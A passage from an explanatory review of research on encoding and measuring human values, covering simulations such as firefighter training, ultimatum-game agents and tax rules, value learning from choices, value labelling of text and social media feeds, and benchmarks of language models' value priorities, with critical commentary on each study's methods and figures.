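| Surgery | +0.8 | −0.5 | Yes |
| New drug | +0.4 | −0.1 | Yes |
| Old drug | +0.3 | −0.3 | No, the new drug is better on both |

The clinician then chooses between surgery and the new drug. This fits the usual view in medical ethics that the four principles have no fixed order. But the test is weak, because the treatment with the highest beneficence score always passes, even if the patient has refused it. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues overstate the result when they say that a protocol made from such choices aligns with all four principles "by construction". They left testing the method on the hospital's own protocols to future work.

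### Training firefighters

*Instilling Organisational Values in Firefighters through Simulation-Based Training* (Osman, Rodriguez-Soto and Sabater-Mir, 2025) applies a similar method to the Catalan Fire Brigade. The researchers worked with members of the brigade to choose two of its values that often conflict. Professionalism means following procedure, including the rules that keep firefighters safe. Proximity means understanding the local community and responding quickly to its needs.

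Their simulation puts one firefighter in a burning block of flats with four people inside. The firefighter chooses among five actions, each scored on both values.

| Action | Professionalism | Proximity |
|---|---|---|
| Evacuate one person | From +1 down to 0 as the fire and visibility get worse | +1 |
| Contain the fire | +0.8 | +0.2 |
| Attack the fire aggressively | +0.6, or +0.3 if the equipment isn't ready | +0.5 |
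| Prepare equipment | +0.5 | −0.1 |
| Find out more about the situation | +1 | −0.5 |

Pointless actions, such as preparing equipment that is already ready, score −1 on both values.

At the start, the fire is moderate, the equipment isn't ready and the firefighter knows little about the building. A trainee who goes straight in to rescue someone gets +1 for proximity but is moderately injured. A second rescue incapacitates her, and the exercise ends with two people still inside and a proximity total of 2. If she finds out more, prepares her equipment and contains the fire before going in, she can rescue all four people without being hurt and then put the fire out. Her proximity total is then 3.8, provided the fire doesn't flare up again. The exercise can therefore teach her that preparation helps the community too, even though both preparatory steps lower her proximity score at first.

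The scores for professionalism are less convincing. Osman and colleagues write that entering a burning building unprepared may violate protocol. Yet an evacuation with people still inside never scores below 0 for professionalism, even in a severe fire with poor visibility, and the score doesn't depend on whether the equipment is ready. Preparing the equipment a second time scores −1, so a trainee could conclude that this is less professional than entering a severe fire with poor visibility. As with p₁, the scores don't match the description, but here the brigade would have to decide how low the score should be.

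By December 2025, Osman and colleagues had built the system and simulated firefighters' actions, but had not yet tried it in real training. They also want to use it to identify which value each trainee puts first. A trainee who goes straight into the building may care most about proximity, or she may not have noticed that her equipment wasn't ready. To tell the difference, trainers would have to ask her about her priorities before the exercise.

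## Simulations and learning algorithms that use encoded values

Researchers can use simulations to test encoded values in two ways. They can give simulated people, usually called agents, explicit values to act on and check whether the agents behave as real people do. They can also simulate a society under a norm that a formula picked to serve some value, and check whether it does. Learning algorithms instead estimate values from behaviour.

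### Agents that divide money

Mercuur, Dignum and Jonker (2019), in *The Value of Values and Norms in Social Simulation*, compared agents with people in the ultimatum game. A proposer demands part of a sum of money, here 1,000 units, and leaves the rest to a responder. They divide the money that way if the responder accepts, and otherwise both get nothing. A responder who cared only about the money would accept any positive offer, but people have turned down as much as 40 per cent of the sum.

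The human data came from five earlier studies, with 5,950 demands and replies in total. In a typical experiment, 16 proposers and 16 responders kept their roles but met a different anonymous partner in each round. In the first round, proposers demanded 562 on average and responders accepted 81 per cent of demands.

Mercuur and colleagues built three kinds of agent, and also tested groups that mixed the last two:

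- Self-interested agents learn by trial and error. They begin with no favourite among eleven possible shares of the money, and the more a share earns them, the more often they choose it.
- Value agents weigh wealth against fairness. More money always satisfies wealth better, while an even split satisfies fairness best.
- Norm agents do what they think others expect. A responder rejects any demand above the average demand it has met so far. A proposer aims halfway between the lowest demand it has had rejected and the highest it has had accepted, so after a rejection at 700 and an acceptance at 550 it asks for 625.

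Mercuur and colleagues combined the value agents' two values, wealth and fairness, with a formula that divides importance by satisfaction, so that a loss counts for more when a value is already poorly satisfied. The agents then made demands between half and everything, as people mostly do. The more obvious formula, which multiplies each value's importance by its satisfaction and adds the results, doesn't produce such demands. Above an even split, every extra 100 units adds 0.1 to the satisfaction of wealth and takes 0.2 from that of fairness. Under that formula, an agent that gives wealth more than twice the importance of fairness would demand everything, and any other agent would demand exactly half.

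A model counted as successful if its averages fell within the 95 per cent confidence interval around the human averages, the range reasonably consistent with the data. For the first round, the agents played until their behaviour settled, on the assumption that people arrive at the laboratory with habits from similar situations.

| Players | Average demand | Spread of demands (standard deviation) | Demands accepted |
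|---|---|---|---|
| People (confidence interval) | 562 (547–576) | 129 | 81% (76–85%) |
| Self-interested agents | 551 | 259 | 60% |
| Value agents | 561 | 104 | 82% |
| Norm agents | 494 | 178 | 50% |

Among groups with one type of agent, only value agents matched the human averages for both demands and acceptance rates. Self-interested proposers made human-like demands, but only because responders rejected 40 per cent of them. Norm agents could also make human-like demands from some starting points, but their acceptance rate always settled near 50 or 100 per cent. Mixed groups matched both averages if they contained only a few norm agents.

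Two adjustable numbers set how much more the value agents cared about wealth than fairness, one for the average and one for the variation among agents. Mercuur and colleagues tried about 80,000 combinations and kept the one that came closest to two human averages. A close match is unsurprising after so many attempts. The spread of demands is a better test because it was not used to choose the combination. On that measure, the value agents came closest to people, but their demands varied somewhat too little.

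In the best combination, the average agent cared more about fairness than about wealth. This result doesn't measure what people value, because the value agents ignore the risk of rejection when they make a demand. A real proposer who wants only money may still ask for 560 because she expects the responder to refuse 900. In the model, her caution would look like concern for fairness. Researchers could distinguish the two motives by having the same people divide money with a partner who can't refuse, or by measuring their values beforehand. Mercuur and colleagues recommend checking the numbers against data on people's values and interviewing players about their reasons.

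### What stays fixed and what changes

Over ten rounds, human proposers gradually demand a little more, while responders accept a little less often at first and a little more often later. Mercuur and colleagues started their agents from the human results of the first round to see which agents would change in the same way.

Value agents could not reproduce the changes, because they don't learn. Norm agents matched the human demands in almost every round, but their acceptance rate fell at once to about half, because after one round a responder's estimate of the norm is the single demand it has seen, and about half of the next demands are higher. Self-interested agents did not match the human averages, though with some settings their averages rose and fell in the same rounds as people's did.

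A mixture of value agents and norm agents matched human behaviour best. With about 10 norm agents among the 32, most of the averages for both demands and acceptances fell within the human range, though the late rise in acceptance was missing. No single mixture fitted everything, since demands fitted best with a large majority of norm agents and acceptances with a majority of value agents.

Mercuur and colleagues conclude that values keep behaviour stable and norms let it change. They assumed the stability of values, since they gave the value agents fixed priorities and no way of learning. The more informative result is that norm agents learned realistic demands from value agents when there were enough of them in the group, but otherwise copied one another and developed a pattern of acceptance that no human group showed.

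Norms may not be the only possible explanation for the change in behaviour. An agent with fixed values that learned which demands responders accept would also change its behaviour, and Mercuur and colleagues did not test such an agent. Real values can also change, as the reciprocal influence between children's values and behaviour suggests. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (Ajmeri, De Vos and colleagues, 2026) treats any match between a group's values and its norms as temporary, because members come and go and both values and norms evolve. Fixed values are a reasonable simplification over ten rounds of a game, but may not be over ten years.

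### Searching for a tax rule

Researchers can also use simulations to find norms rather than to imitate people. In *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, Montes and Sierra (2021) had a program search for the tax rules that best serve a chosen value. They used a version of alignment (the score for how well a norm serves a value) that depends only on the society's final state.

The simulated society has 200 agents with random wealth between 0 and 100, divided by wealth into five equal groups. In each round the agents pay tax into a common fund, the fund grows by 5 per cent, and all of it goes back to the agents. Ten agents always try to evade the tax. The program can adjust twelve numbers: a tax rate for each group, each group's share of the fund, the chance of catching an evader (at most one half) and the size of the fine.

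For equality, Montes and Sierra used the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality:

Gini index = average gap between two agents' wealth ÷ (2 × average wealth)

equality = 1 − 2 × Gini index

If everyone has the same wealth, the index is 0 and equality scores 1. At the start the index is about 0.33, so equality also scores about 0.33.

The program used a genetic algorithm, a search method loosely modelled on evolution. It began with random sets of tax rules and scored each by simulating ten rounds 500 times. It then combined the numbers from high-scoring sets to make new ones, and repeated the process. In a separate search it looked for the rules that best served fairness, which Montes and Sierra defined as evaders ending up in the poorest group:

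fairness = 2 × share of evaders in the poorest group − 1

| | Rules found for equality | Rules found for fairness |
|---|---|---|
| Tax rates, poorest to richest group | 20, 29, 26, 35, 27% | 1, 30, 37, 72, 66% |
| Shares of the fund, poorest to richest | 20, 22, 19, 26, 13% | 2, 23, 42, 24, 9% |
| Chance of catching an evader | 44% | 45% |
| Fine on top of the unpaid tax | 61% | 56% |
| Equality score | 0.95 | 0.60 |
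| Fairness score | −0.28 | 0.93 |

Under the rules for equality, everyone pays roughly the same tax rate and gets back roughly the same amount. If the rate were exactly 27 per cent and the payments exactly equal, the gap between any two taxpayers would shrink by 27 per cent each round, leaving about 4 per cent of it after ten rounds.

Montes and Sierra calculated each rule's Shapley value, a measure from game theory of how much each member contributes to a team. They switched the rules on in every possible combination and averaged how much each rule raised the score. For equality, taxation contributed 0.50, catching evaders 0.08, the division of the fund 0.03 and the fine 0.01. These add up to the rise from 0.33 to 0.95.

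Montes and Sierra probably misread the 0.03 when they infer that inequality falls mostly at tax collection, before the money is paid back. "Switching off" the division of the fund meant giving every group an equal fifth, so the 0.03 compares the program's shares with equal shares, not with paying nothing back. Collecting the same percentage from everyone leaves the Gini index unchanged, because it shrinks the gaps and the average wealth by the same proportion. The index falls instead when everyone gets a similar sum back.

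### When a second value is added

The rules for equality do badly on fairness. Only 36 per cent of evaders end up in the poorest group, compared with 20 per cent expected by chance, and some become much richer than the average taxpayer. The rules for fairness do moderately well on equality, mainly because they make most law-abiding agents poorer as well, which narrows the range of wealth. Montes and Sierra conclude that pursuing equality harms fairness in this society, while pursuing fairness somewhat helps equality.

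The second part of that conclusion depends on a very odd idea of fairness. The poorest group always has 40 members and there are only ten evaders, so at least 30 of its members pay their taxes honestly. Under the "fair" rules, this group receives 2 per cent of the fund. Few people would call that fair, but the formula depends only on where the evaders are. The simulation confirms that the rules satisfy this formula, but that doesn't show they are fair.

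Montes and Sierra's longer account, *Synthesis and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems* (2022), combines the two values by multiplying their scores, and makes the result negative if both scores are negative. This method is deliberately demanding. The equality rules average 0.34 across the two values, but the product of their average scores is −0.27 because one of those scores is negative. For the fairness rules, the product is 0.56.

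Multiplying the two scores, however, can penalise an improvement in one when the other is negative. If fairness stays at −0.28 while equality rises from 0.50 to 0.95, the product falls from −0.14 to −0.27, so maximising the product would favour a less equal society. Montes and Sierra also search for the rules that maximise compatibility, which is the lower of the two scores. Raising one score never lowers this measure.

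The agents in this society don't make decisions either. Evaders try to evade whether the fine is 1 per cent or 100 per cent, so the simulation can't show whether a rule deters anyone. Montes and Sierra left decisions out to keep the example simple, and say that their method could include them. Adding realistic decisions would require a model of how people respond to rules, which the ultimatum game suggests is hard to build even for a single choice.

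### Learning what values mean and how much they weigh

In all these models, someone wrote the formulas by hand. In *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) have a program learn them instead. Given a list of value names, the program first learns what each value means in a particular setting, and then how much weight a particular agent gives it.

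They illustrate the idea with a driver who has two routes. The scores are costs, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| Route | Efficiency (time) | Sustainability (fuel) |
|---|---|---|
| Through the city | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| By motorway | −2.1 | −1.2 |

To learn what a value means, the program uses preference-based reinforcement learning. Experts compare two courses of action by one value at a time, and say how much better one is. The grade runs from 0 to 1, where 0.5 means that the two are equal:

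grade for A over B = e^(score of A) ÷ (e^(score of A) + e^(score of B))

The city route would get a grade of 0.57 over the motorway on efficiency, and the motorway would get 0.69 over the city route on sustainability. The program receives many such grades, but never the scores, and adjusts a neural network until the network's own scores reproduce those grades.

Grades are necessary because the weights depend on how much time the driver gives up for how much fuel, which can't be worked out from a ranking alone. But few people could tell a 0.57 from a 0.60. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suggest having people rate each course of action on a simple scale and calculating the grades from the ratings. This would bring back a familiar problem with questionnaires, that people use rating scales differently.

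The program estimates the weights using inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the goals that would make the observed behaviour the best available. It tries a set of weights, works out how an agent with those weights would act, compares this with the observed behaviour, and adjusts the weights to reduce the difference.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues tested both steps on two simulated tasks. One uses a version of the burning building from the firefighters' training exercise, with professionalism and proximity as the values. The other uses a map of 714 road segments in Shanghai, where drivers care about sustainability, comfort and efficiency.

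| | Firefighters | Drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Graded comparisons per value | 10,000 | 7,000 |
| Correct preferences with learned meanings and true weights | 98.7–99.5% | 100% |
| Correct preferences with learned meanings and learned weights | 99.2–99.6% | 95.0–99.8% |
| Largest error in a weight (weights sum to about 1) | 0.002 | 0.22 |

The accuracy figures show how often the program correctly predicted which of two random courses of action an agent would prefer. They are high, but the conditions were close to ideal. The grades came from the true formulas, so they contained no human error. The program learned the weights from each agent's complete rule for choosing, whereas a real application would have only a sample of trips. All the agents were simulated, and they acted on their values alone unless two options tied.

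Real people may not fit these assumptions. The method assumes that everyone agrees on what a value means, but the two groups of uHelp users did not. It also assumes that people add up their values with fixed weights, a formula under which everyone in the ultimatum game would have demanded half or everything. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge both limits and say their main aim is to test the method on real data.

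### Different values behind the same choice

The largest error in the table is for a simulated driver who gave sustainability no weight, comfort 0.33 and efficiency 0.67. The program estimated these weights as 0.15, 0.41 and 0.45. A driver with the estimated weights would have taken exactly the same routes, apart from ties, so the program reproduced the behaviour but wrongly estimated that the driver gave sustainability some weight.

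This is an identification problem: the same choices are compatible with different values and weights, so the choices alone can't reveal which ones are right. It already arises with the two routes above. Suppose that a driver takes the motorway. It costs her 0.3 in time and saves 0.8 in fuel, so she will choose it whenever

0.8 × weight of sustainability > 0.3 × weight of efficiency

| Weight of efficiency | Weight of sustainability | City | Motorway | Choice |
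|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | −2.0 | −1.2 | Motorway |
| 1 | 1 | −3.8 | −3.3 | Motorway |
| 2 | 1 | −5.6 | −5.4 | Motorway |
| 3 | 1 | −7.4 | −7.5 | City |

Someone who cares only about fuel takes the motorway, and so does someone who gives time twice the weight of fuel. Her choice rules out only a weight for efficiency more than about 2.7 times the weight for sustainability, and that figure depends on the units. If the program measured time in units half as long, all the time scores would double, and half the weight would explain the same choices. One therefore can't infer a person's priorities from a weight without knowing how the program measures each value.

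The driver may also have had another value in mind. Perhaps she finds motorways safer. Tzeng and Dignum (2025), in *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values*, point out that different values can lead to the same behaviour, and that a single abstract value can support opposite conclusions. For example, concern for the community might lead one person to defend a factory for its jobs and another to oppose it for its pollution. A program that assigned the two people different values would be wrong about at least one of them.

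More observations narrow the range of possible weights only if they involve different trade-offs, so a hundred more trips on the original two routes would not help. If the driver later faces a motorway route that is again 0.3 worse on time but only 0.45 better on fuel, and this time she drives through the city, efficiency must have more than 1.5 times the weight of sustainability. Together, the two choices place the ratio between 1.5 and about 2.7.

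On the Shanghai map, roads that save time tend to save fuel as well, so drivers seldom had to choose between the two. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues attribute the wrong weights to this correlation. The weights may also have been wrong because the drivers always took their best route, which shows only which route they ranked first. The simulated firefighters sometimes took a second-best action, and did so more often when it was nearly as good as the best, so their choices also showed how strongly they preferred one action to another.

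Changing the situation can expose a value that the program has missed. If the driver gets an electric car and still takes the motorway, fuel was probably not her main reason. If she switches to the city once the motorway is closed to lorries, safety probably wasn't either. The program can learn more from such changes than from thousands of ordinary trips, because each change removes one possible reason and leaves the others.

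However, if a program assumes that a person acted on a value, no set of her choices can show whether she did. Inverse reinforcement learning will find weights even for a driver who takes the motorway out of habit or because her passengers expect it. It would also have found a low weight for women's independence in many of the Riyadh husbands who took the gift card, although most of them supported women's right to work. To avoid such mistakes, researchers need evidence besides the choice itself, such as a questionnaire completed beforehand, the person's beliefs about what others expect, or her own explanation of the choice.

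## Reading values from text and ranking content by them

If the driver explained why she takes the motorway, researchers could use a program to infer from her explanation whether she cares about safety or fuel. People express values every day in speeches, news articles and social media posts. There is far more of this text than researchers could read, so they have tried to build programs that find the values in it.

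Such a program needs a list of values to use as labels. Annotators read a sample of texts and mark which values each one expresses. Researchers then either train a model on the marked texts or give a general language model definitions of the values in a prompt. For each new text, the model returns a number for every value. Given the sentence "Nobody should wait longer for a bed because they are poor", it might return 0.8 for universalism, 0.4 for benevolence and 0.02 for power. If the program has to answer yes or no for each value, someone must choose a threshold, such as 0.5, above which the value counts as present.

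### The ValueEval tasks

Much of this research uses data from ValueEval, a series of competitions that grew out of a 2022 collection of arguments labelled with values. *The Touché23-ValueEval Dataset for Identifying Human Values behind Arguments* (Mirzakhmedova, Kiesel and colleagues, 2023) describes the data for the 2023 competition, which contains 9,324 arguments from six sources, including religious texts, newspaper editorials and online democracy platforms. Three crowdworkers judged each argument against 54 values. The competing programs had to sort the arguments into 20 broader value categories, as one team explains in *Epicurus at SemEval-2023 Task 4* (2023).

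Researchers usually score these programs with a measure called F1:

F1 = 2 × labels that match ÷ (labels from the program + labels from the annotators)

In *Rudolf Christoph Eucken at SemEval-2023 Task 4*, Saha and Srihari (2023) reported an F1 score of 0.48 for a combination of three models. A program gets this score if, for example, it and the annotators each give 100 labels and 48 of them match.

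The 2024 competition used single sentences from news articles and political manifestos, with Schwartz's 19 values as labels. The English version has about 74,000 sentences, about half of which express no value. The main score was macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the individual values, so a rare value such as humility counts as much as a common one. The best English entry scored only about 0.28. A single sentence contains fewer clues than a whole argument, so the low score doesn't mean that programs had become worse.

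Two studies by Yeste and Rosso (2026) used the same sentences. *Human Values in a Single Sentence* used models small enough for an ordinary graphics card. *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?* varied what each model received along with the sentence.

| Program | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Best English entry in 2024 | about 0.28 |
| Standard trained model, threshold of 0.5 | 0.282 |
| The same model, better threshold | 0.315 |
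| Several trained models combined | 0.332 |
| Trained model given the document and notes on the values | 0.314 |
| Best language model with only a prompt | 0.241 |

About two-thirds of the improvement from 0.282 to 0.332 came from changing the threshold. A model seldom gives a rare value a probability above 0.5, so with that threshold it misses most sentences that express one. The low score for prompted language models is only limited evidence against prompting, because the comparison used three open models from 2024 and 2025 and gave them no labelled examples.

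The surrounding text helped the trained models but not the prompted ones. In one case, a minister argued that the country needed immigration to sustain its living standards. A trained model given only that sentence labelled it as caring. When given the whole document and two notes about societal security, it labelled the sentence as societal security, as the annotators had. But the same notes led it to add societal security to another sentence, which the annotators had marked only as conformity to rules. Yeste and Rosso advise against using such labels to profile individuals, which is sensible because most of the labels for many values are wrong.

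### When readers disagree

*Which Values Do LLMs Confuse?* (Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 language models on an easier task, choosing one of the ten basic values for each of 1,000 short Russian texts. The models chose the expected value 68.3 per cent of the time on average, and the best model did so 85.9 per cent of the time. In about half of the errors, the model chose a value next to the expected one on Schwartz's circle, twice the share expected if the errors were random.

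Some errors went mostly in one direction. The models labelled 29.5 per cent of the universalism texts as benevolence, but only 2.9 per cent of the benevolence texts as universalism. A survey of public debate that relied on these labels would count many demands for equal treatment as stories about personal kindness. Collecting more texts would not correct this, because errors in the same direction do not cancel out.

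The 85.9 per cent is less impressive than it looks. To choose the texts, Chetvergov and colleagues had two other models label 43,165 candidates and kept only the one-third on which both agreed. From these, they took the 100 highest-scoring texts for each value. The value expected for each text was the one these two models had chosen.

Two people then labelled each text independently, and they chose the same value for 62.4 per cent of the texts. Researchers often report such agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance. With ten roughly equally common labels, two people who guessed would agree about 10 per cent of the time, so

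kappa = (0.624 − 0.10) ÷ (1 − 0.10) = 0.58

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Individual annotators matched the expected value 78.1 per cent of the time, less often than the best model did. That model may have been better at recognising values, or it may just label texts much as other language models do.

People agree even less about ordinary social media posts. In *Whose Values?* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2025), 1,079 Americans each rated 30 posts from X, formerly Twitter. After completing a short training and passing a test, they rated how strongly each post expressed each of the 19 values, from 0 to 6. For the post "Not every disability is visible!", everyone saw concern for equality and nobody saw tradition, but people disagreed about humility. Some read the post as a reminder not to judge others too quickly.

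The researchers measured agreement with a rank correlation, which compares how two raters ordered the 19 values for the same post.

| Whose ratings an individual's are compared with | Average rank correlation |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, with only a prompt | 0.165 |
| Another person | 0.201 |
| The average of the other raters | 0.260 |
| GPT-4o, trained on posts with high agreement | 0.294 |
| A model adjusted to the individual | 0.334 |

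Epstein and colleagues warn that this measure makes agreement look low. Most ratings are 0, so a small change in one value's rating can move it past many others in the ranking. If two people each see one faint value in a post, but a different one, their correlation is slightly negative even though they agree about the other 17 values. Comparisons between rows are more reliable than the individual numbers.

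A model can agree with people more often than they agree with one another. Suppose 60 per cent of readers think a post mainly expresses benevolence and 40 per cent think it mainly expresses universalism. Two readers picked at random will agree 52 per cent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). A program that always gives the more popular answer will agree with 60 per cent of readers, without understanding the post any better than they do. If researchers treat the majority's answer as correct, this program scores 100 per cent, even though 40 per cent of readers disagree with it. So when readers often disagree, a perfect score shows only that a program can predict the most common reading.

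Carelessness probably explains some of the disagreement, but not all of it. For 8 of the 19 values, people's own priorities predicted how readily they saw the value in a post. The adjusted model, which used each person's answers to 25 calibration questions, also predicted that person's other ratings better than the general model did. It would not have done so if people had disagreed only at random.

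### Fixed lists and lists for one debate

Readers might agree more if the labels suited the texts better. Liscio, Lera-Leri and colleagues (2023), in *Value Inference in Sociotechnical Systems*, divide the work of inferring values into three steps: identifying the values relevant in a given context, estimating each person's priorities among them, and combining these into priorities for the group. They argue that general lists such as Schwartz's are too broad for practical decisions, and that experts wrote them without involving the people whose values they describe.

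Liscio had already helped to develop an alternative method called Axies. A small group of experts reads what people have written in a debate and lists the values relevant to it. For a debate about pandemic rules, the list might include protecting hospital staff and keeping small shops open, which a general list would include only under broader values such as benevolence or security. Liscio and colleagues admit that participants still have only a passive role, because the experts decide what their comments mean. They propose that software show people the priorities it has inferred and ask for corrections. If someone's estimated priorities look unusual, for instance, it could ask why she voted for a particular proposal.

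If a list of values is made for one debate, nobody can compare its results with those of another debate, or use Schwartz's circle to predict which values will conflict. As a compromise for social media, *Alexandria* (2025) offers a library that combines general lists with lists made for online communities. The community lists add things that Schwartz's list leaves out, such as humour and the quality of a post. But a library that mixes lists has no common map of which values conflict, so users have to work out the trade-offs themselves.

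### Ranking a feed by values

The fullest test of value labels in use is by Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*. They used GPT-4o to rate posts from people's own X feeds on the 19 values, again from 0 to 6. The model received each post's text, images and links, along with definitions of the values and two examples that the researchers had rated. Each user gave every value a weight from −1 (show me less) to 1 (show me more), and the program sorted the posts by

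score = weight₁ × rating₁ + weight₂ × rating₂ + … + weight₁₉ × rating₁₉

Here is how four invented posts would score for a user who sets only three weights.

| Post | Caring (weight 1) | Achievement (weight 0.5) | Reputation (weight −1) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A nurse thanks colleagues who covered her shift | 5 | 1 | 0 | 5.5 |
| Someone shares a photo of lunch | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Someone mocks people who look after sick relatives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
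| A friend boasts about a promotion | 0 | 6 | 4 | −1 |

In the first experiment, 141 American users of X filled in a 57-item version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. The program then ranked about 270 posts from each person's feed by one of that person's most important values, and showed the top 20 next to the top 20 in X's own order. Participants chose which feed contained more content reflecting the value. Each person did this four times, with a different value each time, and could earn a bonus by getting all four right.

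People chose correctly in 76.1 per cent of the trials. If they guessed whenever they couldn't tell, and half of those guesses were right, they could tell in about 52 per cent of trials. Some values were much easier to recognise than others. The figure was about 90 per cent for caring, but 62 per cent for independence of action and 47 per cent for interpersonal conformity, which means not upsetting other people.

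In the second experiment, 250 people set the weights with sliders. Depending on their group, they could move between one and five sliders, or all 19. Those who moved one slider later recognised their own feed 72.6 per cent of the time, compared with 61.5 per cent for those who moved more than one. After the same correction for guessing, people who moved more than one slider could recognise their feed in only about 23 per cent of trials. Moving more than one is the more realistic case, because most people care about more than one value.

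These results show that people often notice the difference. They also support the labels in a way that a comparison with annotators can't, because the participants judged posts from their own feeds. But the experiments did not test whether people preferred the new feed, and each lasted a single session. Among the 47 people who could move every slider, the settings had an average correlation of 0.39 with their questionnaire scores. People's values therefore partly predict what they want to see, but someone who cares about safety, for example, may still not want to read about burglaries.

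Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also found almost no correlation (0.06) between the new order of posts and X's order. They concluded that X's ranking does not reflect the values people want to see, which is too strong, because shuffling the posts at random would also produce a correlation near zero. They cite stronger evidence from an earlier experiment with a narrower aim, in which moving posts with anti-democratic attitudes down the feed caused no measurable loss of engagement.

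They also found that X's own ranking gave the most prominence to hedonism and stimulation, which fits the common complaint that such feeds reward excitement. However, when they checked GPT-4o against human ratings, hedonism and stimulation were two of only three values for which it was less accurate than an individual person. Overall, its average distance from the other raters' consensus was slightly smaller than a person's (0.95 compared with 1.07 points). Epstein and colleagues, using rank correlations on posts from the same collection, found that GPT-4o with only a prompt agreed with people less than they agreed with one another. The two studies used different prompts, sets of posts and measures. The difference in measures may matter because a model can come close to the average rating by giving most values a low number, and still be poor at picking out the values that stand out in a post.

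### Expressing a value and serving it

In the invented feed above, the post that mocks carers scores the same as the photo of lunch because Jahanbakhsh and colleagues defined a rating of 0 to mean either that a value is absent or that the post contradicts it. A user who turns caring all the way up will see more posts that support caring, but this setting can't push hostile posts below irrelevant ones.

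Other researchers treat expression and support as separate questions. In *Investigating Human Values in Online Communities* (2024), annotators ranked sentences by how strongly they expressed a value, whether for or against it, and in a separate task marked whether a sentence supported or violated the value. Epstein and colleagues report that the study found strong opposition to conformity in online forums such as one for vegans. A program that counted only mentions of conformity might wrongly rate it as important to vegans. The 2024 ValueEval data also labels whether a sentence presents a value as attained or constrained, but both studies by Yeste and Rosso merged the two labels.

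A post that clearly supports a value may not serve it. A false story about a neglected patient can express deep concern for the sick and still lead people to harass an innocent nurse. Someone who cares about nature may see so many posts about burning forests that she gives up on protecting it. To find out whether a feed serves a value, researchers would have to measure its effects on users and the people they affect, over months rather than minutes. In Steels's terms, the ranking program is value-aware, but whether it is also value-aligned depends on these effects.

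### Scoring the values of language models

Researchers have also begun to score language models on values, sometimes by having them answer questionnaires written for people. A person's answers are informative because large surveys have shown how answers to different items correlate and how they relate, if weakly, to behaviour. That evidence does not necessarily apply to a model. Its training data probably includes the questionnaires and the theory behind them, so it could give answers that fit Schwartz's circle without acting on any of those values.

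One alternative is to look at the choices a model makes. Chen, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Growth First, Care Second?*, collected 5,728 two-option dilemmas from four Reddit advice forums. GPT-4o named the main value behind each option. For a woman deciding whether to move to a city or stay in her small town, the values were fulfilment and stability. This produced 2,288 different values, which the researchers grouped in stages into four: exploration and growth, security and stability, achievement and impact, and benevolence and connection.

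These four groups look much like the four broad groups on Schwartz's circle, but they are weak evidence for his theory. Chen and colleagues fixed the number of groups in advance, and GPT-4o, which generated the names, was probably trained on many descriptions of the theory.

GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and Gemini-2.5-Flash then chose an option in each dilemma without giving a reason. When the researchers reversed the order of the options, about 92.5 per cent of the choices stayed the same. For each of the four values (growth, security, achievement and benevolence), they calculated how often the models chose it over each of the others, then averaged those three rates. All three models consistently put growth ahead of benevolence.

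This shows what advice these models tend to give, which matters because people ask them for advice. It is less clear that the models chose options because they offered growth. People who write to a careers forum about a new job may already have good reasons to leave the old one, and a model that simply picked the better option would then appear to favour growth. Two of the researchers checked 800 of GPT-4o's value labels and both accepted 92 per cent of them, but accepting a plausible label is easier than arriving at the same one independently.

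A model that recommends one thing in a conversation may do another when it can act. Dong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-ValueBench*, tested this with agents, meaning language models that carry out tasks with software tools. They built 394 simulated environments and 4,335 tasks, each with an unstated conflict between two values drawn from 28 lists. For each task, psychologists checked two reference solutions, one favouring each value, and a scoring guide based on them. Another language model then used the guide to score the agent's actions. The researchers ran 14 models from ten families in four harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools, and collected more than 60,000 runs.

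Dong and colleagues also presented the same conflicts to four of the models as multiple-choice questions, and the models' priorities were very different from those in the agent tasks. They support this with a theorem that the two sets of scores are identical exactly when the two settings produce the same behaviour. The theorem can't show that the behaviour differs, so their claim depends on the experiment. But the experiment varies the measuring method as well as the setting. A judge has to interpret an agent's actions but not a multiple-choice answer, so some of the difference in priorities may come from the judge.

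The results for different lists are also hard to reconcile. On a list of moral concerns, care or loyalty came first for 11 of the 14 models, and on a list of everyday values, family loyalty was in the top two for 10 of them. But on Schwartz's list, benevolence, which covers care and loyalty towards people one knows, was generally among the lowest. If the scores measured a stable priority, they should not depend so much on which list the researchers used. The lists differ in their tasks and in the values that care is compared with, which could explain the discrepancy. Either way, the low score for benevolence does not confirm that models put growth before care.

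The same model's scores also changed with the harness, and even more when the researchers added instructions, known as skills, that favoured one value. A value score therefore describes a model together with its harness and instructions. People's behaviour depends on their situation too, but a nurse who moves to another clinic keeps her priorities, and researchers can measure them before she moves. To show that a model has priorities in a comparable sense, researchers would have to score it on one set of tasks and use the scores to predict its actions in new tasks, with a different harness and a different judge. The scores would also have to predict those actions better than the instructions alone do.

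## Recording values as what people attend to when they choose

The programs described so far attach a number to a word, such as benevolence or fairness. Joe Edelman of the Meaning Alignment Institute, a research group, thinks a word on its own leaves out too much. Two people can both rate honesty 6 out of 7 and mean different things by it, a problem that Gibbins and Walker had already raised about Rokeach's rankings. In *Values, Preferences, Meaningful Choice*, Edelman (2021) proposes recording what a person attends to when making a certain kind of choice, and why.

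### Attention policies

Edelman points out that much of a choice happens before a person has any options to compare. Someone who makes a joke in a meeting chose it over a weaker joke or silence, but she thought of it only because she had been looking for witty things to say. Edelman calls this an attentional policy, a standing practice of looking for certain things in a certain kind of situation. He thinks the policy reveals more about her than the joke does. Such policies also compete, because someone looking for jokes has less attention for how her colleagues feel.

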